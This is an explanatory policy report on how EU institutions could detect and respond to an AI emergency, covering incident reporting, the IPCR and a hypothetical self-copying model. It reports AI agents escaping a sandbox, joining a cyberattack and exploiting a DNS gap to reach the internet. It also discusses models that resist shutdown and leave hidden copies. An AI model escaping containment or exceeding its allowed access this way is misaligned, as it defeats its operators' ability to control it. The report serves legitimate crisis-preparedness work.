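# EU crisis coordination and the solidarity clause in an AI emergency

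## What is an AI emergency, and who in the EU can act in one?

The 27 member states of the European Union (EU) have given some of their powers to common institutions and kept the rest. The EU has several standing arrangements for large emergencies such as floods, terrorist attacks and epidemics. An AI emergency would test these arrangements in an unfamiliar way, because governments might have to stop an AI system within hours or days while the company that built it, the computers that run it and the people it endangers are in different countries. No single EU body takes charge of every crisis, so who could order the system stopped depends on the kind of emergency and on which institution holds which power.

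### The institutions and how they vote

Most crisis decisions that governments take together go through the Council, where ministers of the 27 member states decide. Member states take turns holding the Presidency, which chairs most Council meetings, for six months each. Ireland holds it until the end of December 2026, and Lithuania takes over in January. The Presidency's work is mostly chairing and brokering, but in an emergency it also decides whether to activate the Council's crisis arrangements. Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors to the EU, prepares the Council's decisions and can meet at short notice because its members work in Brussels.

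The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and enforces many of them. Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models (those that can do many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots). The European Council is a separate body from the Council. It brings together the heads of state or government, who set political direction at summits but do not pass laws.

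The Council usually decides by qualified majority. A Commission proposal passes if at least 15 of the 27 member states (55%) vote for it and those states hold at least 65% of the EU's population. At least four governments must withhold their votes to block it, however large their countries are. The main exception to majority voting is foreign and security policy, where governments must in principle agree unanimously, so any one of them can veto a decision.

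### What the EU may do, and in what form

A majority in the Council is useful only where the EU has the power to act. The EU has only the powers that member states have conferred on it in the treaties. *Managing Crises, Sharing Power* (Hollander and van Loon, 2026), a study for the Dutch institute Clingendael, divides these into three groups. In a few fields, such as trade policy, the EU has exclusive power. In others, such as energy and the internal market (the EU's common market for goods and services), it shares power with the member states and can make binding law, normally by agreement between the Council and the elected European Parliament. In the third group, it may only support, coordinate or complement what the member states do.

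Civil protection, which means preparing for disasters and helping their victims, belongs to that last group under Article 6 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). Article 196 TFEU lets the EU encourage cooperation between national services but bars it from harmonising national laws. So the EU cannot make decisions for national governments in the field that sounds closest to an emergency.

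The internal market gives the EU a much firmer legal basis for acting, and the EU has used it for security purposes before. Hollander and van Loon cite its cybersecurity directive, which rests on the internal-market power in Article 114 TFEU. The AI Act rests mainly on the same article. The treaties also contain a few emergency clauses, some of which let the Council adopt measures on a Commission proposal without a vote in the Parliament.

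The cause of a crisis can determine which of these powers is available. Hollander and van Loon found this in their study of the Baltic Sea, where ships have damaged pipelines and data cables. Deliberate damage is a security matter led by the member states and NATO, while the EU institutions have a larger part if the damage is accidental. Investigators often cannot tell which it was, and around a fifth of the roughly 150 cases of cable damage recorded worldwide each year remain unexplained. An AI system found running where it should not be would raise the same difficulty, because a design fault, a thief and a hostile state might all leave similar traces in the first hours.

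The form of an EU measure matters as well as its subject. A regulation is law throughout the EU and binds governments, companies and individuals without needing a national law to put it into effect. A decision binds those it names, which can be a single company. A recommendation binds nobody, though a press release might make it sound much like a regulation. If the Council recommended that governments suspend a training run (the long computation that produces a model), a government that ignored it would break no law.

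The EU has three general arrangements for large emergencies. The Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR) is the Council's framework for sharing information and preparing political decisions in a major crisis. Through the Union Civil Protection Mechanism, a country struck by disaster can request and receive teams, equipment and expertise from other countries and the EU. The solidarity clause, Article 222 TFEU, requires the EU and its member states to assist a member state hit by a terrorist attack or a natural or man-made disaster, if that state asks.

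### Where an AI emergency begins

The EU treaties do not mention AI, and researchers disagree on where an AI emergency begins. Much of the recent writing concerns loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the strict definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

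Others use "loss of control" for milder events. In July 2026, thousands of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of their sandbox, a computing environment walled off from the internet, while the US company OpenAI was testing them. Hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). The newsletter Transformer called this a textbook case of loss of control because the agents had acted in ways OpenAI did not intend. It probably did not meet the stricter definition. OpenAI discovered the agents on 20 July and moved to shut them down, then paused training for two weeks.

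Neither usage suits a government deciding whether to step in. The strict definition applies only once the easier remedies are no longer available, and the loose one covers mishaps that a company can fix by itself. A more useful definition is that an AI emergency exists when an AI system has caused serious harm, or credibly may do so soon, and the company's own controls and ordinary supervision look too slow or too weak to prevent it. This covers damage already done, credible danger without damage, and deliberate misuse, which raise different questions for the authorities.

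When damage has already happened, someone has to help the victims and establish the facts. The Hugging Face attack is one such case, though it is debatable whether it was grave enough to count as an emergency. OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens more incidents, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia. It has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

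In deliberate misuse, the system does what its user wants, which might be to help design a pathogen or attack a power grid. Investigators then have a culprit to look for, and health, police and cybersecurity authorities already know how to do part of the work. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) treats biological and cyber threats as classes separate from loss of control, and judges that existing state institutions could handle some of the response to them. It finds much less existing capacity for dealing with loss of control. These ratings are provisional because the research team did the scoring itself and covered only 13 of the 65 government capabilities on its list.

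The most awkward situation for a government is a credible danger that has not yet caused any damage. The evidence may consist of computer logs and the word of a few employees. A minister who acts on it may close a valuable business over a false alarm, but waiting for proof may mean waiting until a disaster happens.

### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

An incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026 gives some idea of the scale and speed involved. The company was training an agent on a task that involved searching for information. The agent should have had access only to a stored, offline copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use, and used that gap to send queries to a public chatbot.

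Fortune (2026) reported that rules OpenAI had announced in August required staff to pause a run immediately if they could not dismiss an alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. But according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

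OpenAI first stopped the affected run and later decided to pause other training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to the incident report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates that decision to 25 September, five days after the incident. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October.

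This was a small incident involving limited internet access and no reported harm. The company owned the machines, employed the people who understood them and needed nobody's permission to switch them off. It still took hours to stop one run and, according to Condon, days to decide on the rest. A government would start with less information and would first have to identify a legal power to act.

No government ordered any of it, either. OpenAI's action was a pause, which the company could end when it chose. A halt is an enforceable order to stop training, running or supplying an AI system, and the US government showed no wish to issue one. According to Condon, President Trump told reporters that same week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

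### What a response would need

Gruetzemacher divides the handling of a loss-of-control incident into detection, verification, response and recovery. Someone has to notice that a system is acting outside its limits and tell an authority that can act. Someone else has to check that the report is true, and preferably this isn't left to the company alone.

The response itself begins with containment, which means cutting the system off from the data centres and networks it needs to run. For the worst cases, Gruetzemacher also includes power supplies, and accepts that shutting them down could itself cause catastrophic damage. A system that works against its operators may have left dormant copies on other devices, and if the authorities lift the restrictions before tracing and removing those copies, they would have to contain the system again. Recovery then means restoring whatever the incident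 or the shutdown broke. Governments would also have to inform the public, early enough for hospitals and banks to switch to other systems, but without revealing to an attacker where to look.

How much of this officials can prepare in advance depends on whether the system is resisting. For accidents, such as AI systems interacting faster than people can follow, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those already used in stock exchanges and nuclear reactors. Against a system that adapts to each countermeasure, the paper recommends a planned series of increasingly severe steps, authorised at the level of national security. If the system has spread across a border, states must coordinate or violate each other's sovereignty.

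The parts also depend on each other. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. A country that can trace copies of an AI system but cannot order a data centre to switch them off may therefore achieve nothing useful.

### A hypothetical case

Mengesha and colleagues suggest that governments imagine an unreleased model copying itself to rented cloud computers, and ask who would detect it today, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult, and what legal powers it would need.

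In a similar hypothetical case inside the EU, a US company trains a model in State A, runs copies of it in State B and has its EU subsidiary in State C. Some of the company's staff report that the model has copied itself beyond the machines assigned to it. Nobody has yet been harmed. State A wants a halt, but State B does not.

State B may be acting reasonably, since its government may doubt the staff's report, or its hospitals and businesses may depend on the copies that run there. State A cannot solve the problem alone. It can shut down the training run on its territory if its own law allows, but its officials have no authority over a data centre in State B. State C has the company's legal address in the EU but perhaps none of the relevant computers. The extra copies might be in any of the three states, in a fourth, or outside the EU. The danger is credible but no damage has occurred yet,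 and it is uncertain whether the cause is an accident, a system that resists control or a person who helped the model to spread.

### Convening, coordinating and compelling

The least the EU could do about the disagreement between State A and State B is convene ministers or ambassadors and give them all the same information. That has some value when half of the governments know only what they have read in the news. But convening obliges nobody to do anything, and State B's minister could hear the evidence and still leave the copies running.

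Coordination requires more of the governments, which must agree who will do what and when, and then each use their own legal powers. For instance, States A, B and C might cut off the model at the same hour, so that it has less chance to move between countries, while a shared team looks for more copies. State B can refuse to take part, in which case the other governments can still coordinate among themselves, but the copies in State B keep running.

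Compelling requires binding power, the legal authority to make a government or a company act or stop, with a consequence for refusal. Compelling is the only one of these tasks that does not depend on State B changing its position.

The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues provides a little evidence of how much the difference matters. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every strategy the team tried. The order changed when the team counted only measures that would stop the crisis without severe side effects. Mobilising institutions then met that standard in 4% of scenarios, while containing an AI system already in use met it in 32%, more than any other capability. The percentages mean little with so few ratings, but the pattern is plausible because nearly every crisis requires institutions to meet, while the outcome of some crises depends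 on whether anyone can switch the AI systems off.

In the hypothetical case, a binding order could be addressed to State B or to the company. An order to State B would require a power over a national government, which the Council cannot create by qualified majority if the treaties do not provide it. An order to the company could go to its subsidiary in State C and might stop the copies in State B without State B's agreement, but only on machines that the company still controls.

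## How would news of an AI emergency reach EU leaders?

A warning about an AI emergency can reach EU institutions by two official routes. The first runs from the AI company, which has reporting duties under the AI Act, to the Commission's AI Office. The second runs from the national teams that handle cyberattacks, through a network of crisis managers, to the Council.

A government that knows of the danger can also tell the others directly. In the hypothetical case, State A already wants a halt, so its minister can phone the other ministers, or its ambassador can raise the matter in Coreper the same day. The official routes matter most when no government knows about the danger yet, or when the only government that knows would rather not tell the others.

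### What the company must report

The AI Act classes the most capable general-purpose AI models as models "with systemic risk". *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires their providers to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". Providers must tell national authorities only "as appropriate", so a government may not hear from the company directly.

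Article 55 does not set a reporting deadline in days. The deadlines are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), which companies can use to show that they comply with the Act. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still report serious incidents and satisfy the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

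A company that has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must report a serious incident by a deadline that depends on the harm. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by the Dutch AI policy organisation ALLAI, gives the deadline as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a violation of fundamental rights. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, also lists a five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach. At least for critical infrastructure, the company must report if it reasonably suspects that its model was the cause, even if it has no proof.

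After the first report, the company must send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The reports must cover the timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the model's part in the chain of events, the root cause and what the company has done about it. The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025). It also expects companies to collect relevant information before anything goes wrong. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, explains that the early signs of an incident may be scattered or overwritten by the time a company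 notices it.

These deadlines suit an investigation better than an emergency. OpenAI took five days to decide on its wider pause in September 2026, so a report with a five-day deadline could have arrived on the day of that decision, too late for any authority to influence it. The Commission could argue that "without undue delay" means within hours when the danger is grave, even if the Code allows longer, but a company's lawyers would probably cite the Code's deadlines.

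### Dangers that have not yet caused harm

A bigger problem is what counts as a serious incident. According to *Article 3* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, it is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
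- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition covers an incident that "leads to" harm and does not mention incidents that could. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) also finds that all four categories require harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for fundamental rights. The infrastructure category is narrow even for harm that has occurred, because it requires the disruption to be irreversible, and most blackouts are hard to call irreversible when engineers can eventually repair them.

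The escape in the hypothetical case has not hurt anyone, so it is not a serious incident under Article 3, and Article 55 does not oblige the company to report it. The Code goes a little further, because the escape looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, and a signatory would have five days to report it. But a cybersecurity breach is not one of the four harms in the Act, so a reluctant company could argue that a voluntary code cannot extend its duty under the Act.

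The Act may also not cover unreleased models. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. This exclusion would not help the company in the hypothetical case if customers in State B already use the model, but it might help a company whose model escaped during training. However, Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development, which suggests that at least some duties begin before release. A company that wanted to stay silent about an unreleased model would have an arguable case, and a court would not have time to settle it during an emergency.

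The reporting duty also falls on the company, but in the hypothetical case some of its employees raise the alarm, and their managers may not believe them. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories must give users and other outsiders a clear way to report incidents, but those reports go to the company too.

Article 73 of the Act places a separate reporting duty on providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning systems for sensitive uses such as running critical infrastructure. These providers report serious incidents to national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). This duty has the same gap because the Act has only one definition of a serious incident.

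### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Act does provide one way to raise a warning before any harm occurs. The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to a scientific panel, and its *AI Scientific Panel* page lists alerts about systemic risks among the panel's core tasks. Under *Article 90* in the Commission's online edition, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The alert must describe the facts, give reasons and name a contact at the company that provides the model. If the evidence reached the panel, the hypothetical case would probably qualify, since the escaped copies could be in several member states.

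But the procedure could take weeks. At least a simple majority of the panel must support an alert, which means 31 experts if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office then has two weeks to process it under the implementing rules, which Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025) reproduces. If the AI Office asks for more evidence, the two weeks start when the evidence arrives. It must then either use its powers, which range from demanding information to restricting the model, or close the alert. It can act within hours if the evidence is alarming enough, but the rules do not require it to.

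The Commission must inform the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, before it uses those powers in response to an alert. This guarantees governments at least one notice. If the AI Office closes the alert instead, Article 90 does not require it to tell them anything.

### The cyber route

Cyber reporting is faster. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, covers 18 sectors, including energy, health and digital infrastructure. According to Legiscope's *NIS2 Incident Reporting*, an organisation in these sectors must send an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. A newer law, the Cyber Resilience Act, applies to manufacturers of digital products. Since 11 September 2026, they have had 24 hours to warn of any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.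 The warning goes to the national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

The cyber rules also cover some dangers that have not caused damage. The Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation on an EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025), usually called the Cyber Blueprint, bases its definitions largely on NIS2. An incident is significant if it has caused, or is capable of causing, severe disruption or considerable damage.

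NIS2 requires a report only if there has been an incident, meaning an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. If the model in the hypothetical case broke into a data centre in State B, the operator would have to send a warning within a day. If it rented the machines like an ordinary customer, as in the scenario that Mengesha and colleagues suggest, the operator might notice nothing unusual and would have nothing to report. The AI company has arguably suffered a breach of confidentiality, because its model files have left its control. But AI development is not among the sectors NIS2 lists, so the company may not have to report under the directive.

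Once a national response team has a report, the Blueprint recommends a path upwards:

1. The team shares the information with its counterparts in other member states, through what is called the CSIRTs network.
2. That network advises EU-CyCLONe, the network of national cyber crisis authorities, on whether the incident may be large-scale. This means that the incident is too much for one member state to handle or has a significant impact on at least two.
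3. EU-CyCLONe assesses the consequences, proposes ways to limit them and briefs the Council.
4. The Council decides on a response. The Presidency may open a page on the IPCR web platform where governments and EU institutions can exchange information, and it decides whether to activate the IPCR itself.

The Blueprint is a recommendation, so it makes none of these steps compulsory. NIS2 does require the two networks to exist and sets their tasks, but each network decides whether to activate.

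Some of the preparation is not yet due. EU-CyCLONe has until June 2027 to agree on a common severity scale for incidents, which would help if State A and State B described the same event differently. The Commission is due to propose a set of secure communication tools by the end of 2026, and the Council and the networks are meant to agree on it by the end of 2027. Officials would need such tools if a capable AI system, or the person using it, might be reading their messages. The Blueprint's annex lists crisis bodies for individual sectors, such as a coordination group for electricity and a crisis cell for aviation, but it has no entry for digital infrastructure, where an escaped model would be running.

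The cyber route can also bring practical help. The Cyber Solidarity Act of 2024 set up the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, through which governments can call on specialists from trusted private companies. The Blueprint says the specialists should be deployed within 24 hours of a request. State A could use them to search its networks for copies of the model. State B would have to make its own request. The specialists would have no power to order a data centre to switch anything off.

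The table shows where the two routes contain duties and where they depend on someone's judgement.

| Step | Time limit | Duty or choice |
|---|---|---|
| AI company reports a serious incident to the AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Duty; signing the Code is voluntary |
| Scientific panel alerts the AI Office | None | Choice |
| AI Office processes a panel alert | Two weeks once complete | Duty to decide, but no duty to intervene |
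| Commission informs the AI Board | Before it uses its powers after an alert | Duty |
| Organisation covered by NIS2 reports a significant incident | 24 hours for the early warning | Duty |
| National teams share information with each other | None | Encouraged |
| EU-CyCLONe briefs the Council | None | Recommended |
| Presidency activates the IPCR | None | Choice |

### From the AI Office to the Presidency

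Even if the company reports promptly and the AI Office takes the report seriously, neither Article 55 nor Article 90 requires the AI Office to alert the Presidency, or even the Emergency Response Coordination Centre (ERCC), the Commission's round-the-clock crisis centre. The implementing rules on handling panel alerts don't require it either.

The Blueprint does not fill the gap. It recommends that all actors pass on signs of a potential large-scale cyber incident to the relevant networks. That is broad enough to include the AI Office, but the annex on the roles of EU bodies has no entry for it. Confidentiality might also delay a warning. Article 55 protects the information that companies hand over, including trade secrets, and a cautious official may want legal advice before sending it to 27 governments.

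In practice the gap may be small, because the AI Office is part of the Commission, which is involved in almost all the other crisis arrangements. The Commission runs the ERCC and takes part in EU-CyCLONe, as a full member when an incident is likely to have a significant impact on services that NIS2 covers and as an observer otherwise. It also helps to write the situation reports that ministers use when the IPCR is active. Its internal alert system, ARGUS, covers foreseeable or imminent threats as well as crises that have already begun. An official in the AI Office could therefore raise the alarm in several ways without leaving the Commission. Whether the official did so on a Saturday night would depend on internal procedures and on their willingness to act. A short rule setting a threshold and a deadline for raising the alarm would be an easy improvement.

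### The response to AI hacking in 2026

The EU had some practice with this in 2026, when AI models became good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to worry the cybersecurity authorities. ENISA (2026) responded with a paper, *ENISA's view on Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era*. It had an internal draft on 4 May, sent a version to EU-CyCLONe and the CSIRTs network on 8 May, added their comments on 29 May and 11 June, and published the paper on 7 July. So the people who would manage a cyber crisis were discussing advanced AI with each other by early May. Two months is a reasonable time for writing guidance, but it is little evidence of how fast they would move in an emergency.

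The paper's figures suggest that EU leaders would have to move very fast. Attackers can turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack within 15 minutes, and the median time from breaking in to stealing data is down to 72 minutes. One company told ENISA that its count of officially catalogued flaws rose from about 80 in the first quarter of 2025 to almost 500 a year later, then to about 500 a day when it began using tools based on the most advanced AI.

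ENISA warns that incidents could surge in many places at once and exceed what national authorities can handle. If hundreds of reports meet the legal threshold, response teams need a way to decide which to read first, because one of them might warn of an escaped model. The paper's non-binding recommendations are that governments plan for extra capacity, set clear rules for prioritising and escalating incidents, and rehearse handling several incidents at once. It also describes an "authority gap", in which the committees that approve changes to computer systems cannot meet in the few minutes available. Ministers deciding on a halt would have the same problem on a larger scale.

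On the same day, the European Commission adopted its own response, the *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its main promises are an EU capacity to evaluate AI models, due in 2027, a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity work, and guidance on how AI companies should give European organisations access to models with advanced cyber skills. The plan creates no new power to stop a model. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models, which the plan mentions, come from the AI Act and began to apply on 2 August 2026. The access guidance "will not introduce new obligations for providers".

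The plan's contingency measures cover only what the EU should do if a company or a foreign government cuts Europeans off from an advanced model. The evaluation capacity is more useful here, because the Commission expects it to produce early warnings when evaluators identify a risk. The AI Office would then have some evidence that did not come from the company, at least for models that companies submit for testing. News of an escape that begins after the tests would still have to reach the AI Office in some other way.

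### Proposals for earlier alarms

Gomez and colleagues propose rules for deciding when an AI incident should trigger an international response. Their eight criteria form a flowchart with three possible results: escalate (countries need to coordinate), alert (they should share information or offer support) or discard. An incident goes straight to escalation, even without confirmed harm, if a model helps someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, if a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) leak, or if a developer loses control of its system. The hypothetical case would go straight to escalation.

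The argument for acting this early is that there may be little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see the whole chain of events. A developer may know that its model's weights have leaked but never learn what the thief does with them. Gomez and colleagues point to the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. They also borrow from EU financial regulation, which requires firms to assess computer incidents together if they have the same root cause. That could catch a series of small escapes that each seem too minor to bring to a minister.

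The smallpox comparison is helpful but imperfect, because there is no agreed test for loss of control, whereas a laboratory can confirm smallpox. Still, a company might see in its logs within hours that a model is running where it should not be, while the harm might take weeks to appear. A rule triggered by the escape itself would give governments more time but also cause more false alarms.

The team tested its criteria on ten incidents. Five were escalated, two led to an alert and three were discarded. The one case classed as loss of control, in which an autonomous agent acted against its developer's intentions, led only to an alert, and an alleged plot to use the poison ricin was discarded. This was a desk exercise on cases the team had picked itself, so it is better evidence of gaps in such rules than of how well they would work under pressure.

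Governments have so far agreed to the much looser Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents, but the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. If the company in the hypothetical case were a signatory and States A and B were not, the two states might have to rely on France to pass on the warning.

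## What does the Council's crisis response mechanism do once it is switched on?

The Presidency can activate the Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR) once it has received a warning. Governments and EU institutions then get shared situation reports and a common place to exchange documents. The stronger of the IPCR's two modes adds meetings at which they draft a joint response. Activation doesn't give anyone a new power to stop an AI system. The rules are in the Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/1993* (2018).

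The mechanism grew out of the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Madrid and London bombings and the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. On its page *The integrated political crisis response (IPCR)*, the Council of the EU explains that it adopted its first crisis coordination arrangements in 2006, as a platform for exchanging information and coordinating national action. The IPCR followed in June 2013. It was more flexible and made more use of existing staff and structures. Governments used it mainly to share information, on subjects such as Ebola, Yemen and Ukraine, until the Presidency first activated it in October 2015, over migration. The 2018 decision put these political arrangements into a legal act, which fixed who does what in a crisis but didn't widen the EU's powers.

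### Who can activate it

Under Article 4 of the decision, the Presidency alone decides whether to activate the IPCR in full, though any government may invite it to do so. Before deciding, the Presidency must consult the Commission and the High Representative, the EU's foreign policy chief, and it consults the affected member states "as appropriate". There is no vote, and none of those consulted has a veto, so State B in the hypothetical case could object to the activation but not block it. The Presidency is obliged to activate the IPCR in full only when a member state has invoked the solidarity clause, and it must then do so at once.

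This works less well if State B holds the Presidency, because it could refuse State A's request for activation. The decision partly addresses this by letting the Council's own civil servants, the Commission and the European External Action Service (EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service) jointly start the weaker, information-sharing mode. They must consult the Presidency but do not need its consent. However, only the Presidency can then move to full activation, and it can also scale the response down or end it. Unless State A invoked the solidarity clause, State B could keep the IPCR in its weaker mode for the rest of its six-month term. Ministers could still discuss the model elsewhere, but without the support of the full mechanism.

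### Would an AI emergency qualify?

An AI emergency could almost certainly qualify as a crisis under Article 3, which defines one as "a situation of such a wide-ranging impact or political significance" that it requires timely coordination and response at EU political level. The definition doesn't list causes or set a minimum number of victims. Because either wide-ranging impact or political significance is enough, a danger that has not hurt anyone can still qualify. The escaped model in the hypothetical case could therefore be a crisis for the Council even though it is not a serious incident under the AI Act. Three member states have a stake in the model and two of them openly disagree about whether to shut it down, which would be politically significant by any ordinary reading. OpenAI's containment failure of September 2026 is a more doubtful case, since the company dealt with it alone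 and nobody reported any harm.

Past Presidencies have also activated the IPCR as a precaution. Belgium did so in April 2024, about six weeks before the European elections, because of the risk of foreign interference. EU leaders had just asked for cooperation against disinformation, including disinformation spread with AI. So AI has already been part of the reason for one activation, but as a tool used by people rather than a system acting outside its limits.

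In 2026 the Cypriot Presidency activated the mechanism over an outbreak of hantavirus, a rodent-borne infection that spreads poorly between people, while the EU's disease agency still rated the risk to the public as very low. Politis' *Cyprus Activates EU Crisis Mechanism to Monitor Hantavirus Outbreak* quotes the Presidency as saying that this was a precaution and did not mean the danger had grown. A Presidency can take the same precaution when an AI model may be copying itself.

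State B's lawyers might make a weak argument from the decision's definition of "response", which covers action to address a crisis's "adverse consequences". They could say that a halt before any harm has no consequences to address, but an escape itself has consequences, such as the cost of finding the copies. Even if State B raised this argument at the meeting, the Presidency could still activate the IPCR.

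### Two modes of activation, or three

Article 2 provides for two modes. In information-sharing mode, officials build a clear picture of the situation and prepare for a possible full activation. In full activation, participants prepare response measures. But the Council of the EU's leaflet *How does the integrated political crisis response (IPCR) mechanism work?* (2018) lists monitoring as a third mode.

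Monitoring means only that the Council's civil servants, with the Presidency's agreement, open a page on the IPCR web platform for existing reports, and nobody has to write new ones. Sweden's government wrote in a note to the member states' ambassadors, *IPCR working methods under the Swedish Presidency* (Council of the EU, 2023), that monitoring is "not considered a true activation". But the Council wrote on its web page that Spain decided in October 2023 to "activate" the IPCR in monitoring mode.

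According to the Council of the EU's infographic *How the IPCR crisis response mechanism works*, monitoring provides existing reports and a round-the-clock contact point, and information-sharing adds new analysis. Only full activation brings crisis meetings of ambassadors or ministers and proposals for EU action. A headline saying the EU had "activated its crisis mechanism" over a rogue AI model could therefore refer to anything from a shared web page to ministers drafting emergency measures.

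### Who meets, and what they know

The main tool of full activation is the roundtable, an informal crisis meeting that the Presidency convenes and chairs. The Presidency must invite the Commission, the EEAS and the office of the European Council's President. Under Article 7, it can also invite affected member states, outside experts, international organisations and non-EU governments. It could bring the AI Office, the company's engineers and a US official into the same meeting, which would be useful when the company is American and knows the model best.

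Roundtables usually bring together working-level officials, but according to the Swedish note, ambassadors or ministers can meet in the same format. The Presidency can invite all 27 governments or only those most affected. In the hypothetical case, it might start with States A, B and C, which would be quicker and make a leak less likely. But a fourth state might have copies of the model on its territory and learn about them late.

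The meetings on Iran in March 2026 give an idea of what participants do. The second, on 10 March, opened with briefings from the EEAS and the Commission, according to the Cyprus News Agency's *Cyprus Presidency convenes meeting on Middle East crisis* (2026). Officials then went through energy supplies and prices, migration, transport and foreign information manipulation, and the EU police agency Europol contributed information on security. Governments asked clarifying questions and exchanged information. The agency does not mention any joint measure from the meeting. Participants may have agreed more than it reported, but the agenda suggests the meeting was mainly for sharing information.

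Between meetings, governments rely on written integrated situational awareness and analysis (ISAA) reports. The Commission and the EEAS write them for a limited readership, and the Presidency decides which questions they cover. They describe what has happened, what each government has done or plans to do, and how the crisis may develop. These reports could be the IPCR's most valuable contribution to an AI emergency, because State A and State B may disagree mainly about the facts. Both could learn from a joint report how many copies the investigators have found, which ones the company still controls, and what hospitals in State B would lose in a shutdown.

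Article 8 requires the Commission and the EEAS to produce the mechanism's reports within their existing means. They cannot hire AI specialists for the emergency, so the technical parts would probably depend on a few people in the AI Office who would be busy responding to it. Coreper can allow non-EU countries to read the reports, which might encourage the United States to share what it knows in return.

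The reports and other documents circulate on the IPCR web platform. Only people named by governments, the Council's secretariat, the Commission, the EEAS and relevant EU agencies have access. The AI company is not on that list, and users may not pass it information from the platform unless Coreper explicitly agrees. This is a sensible default when the company's systems may be compromised or its managers may want to play down the incident. The platform also cannot carry documents above the lowest EU classification level. An intelligence report that a hostile state had stolen the model would probably travel through separate, more secure channels, and officials would have to combine the two sets of information themselves.

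Activation also makes the ERCC, the Commission's crisis centre, the central 24-hour contact point between national authorities and officials in Brussels. If the company finds another copy at night, the ERCC can help get the news to the right ministry, but it can't make the ministry act.

### What governments may keep to themselves

All of this depends on what governments choose to share. Article 8 requires member states only to try ("shall endeavour") to contribute relevant information in good time. The decision sets no deadline for answering a question and no penalty for ignoring it.

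Governments also have a firm right to withhold information. The decision's preamble recalls Article 346 TFEU, under which no member state has to supply information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. The state itself makes that judgement, at least at first. If State B's armed forces or intelligence services used the model, its government might decline to say where the copies run or what they do. The other governments could not quickly check whether the reason was genuine.

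Governments usually have good reasons to be open about floods and epidemics, because they want help and cannot hide the damage for long. State B has an incentive to withhold information, because it wants the copies to keep running and revealing more about them may strengthen State A's argument for a halt. The company's duty under the AI Act to report a serious incident to the Commission is stricter than any duty the IPCR places on State B to inform State A.

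### From a draft to a law

Suppose that a roundtable in full activation drafts a measure to suspend the model across the EU. The draft would then take the following path:

1. Participants agree on a text under the Presidency's leadership. They can adopt operational conclusions, for example on who will search for copies, but the Swedish note is clear that a roundtable is not "a decision-making forum".
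2. The Presidency takes the draft to Coreper, which oversees the IPCR by default. The ambassadors look for a compromise, and the Presidency may also consult the Council's specialised working parties.
3. Ministers in the Council discuss the draft and decide. If the question is too political for them, the heads of state or government can take it up in the European Council.

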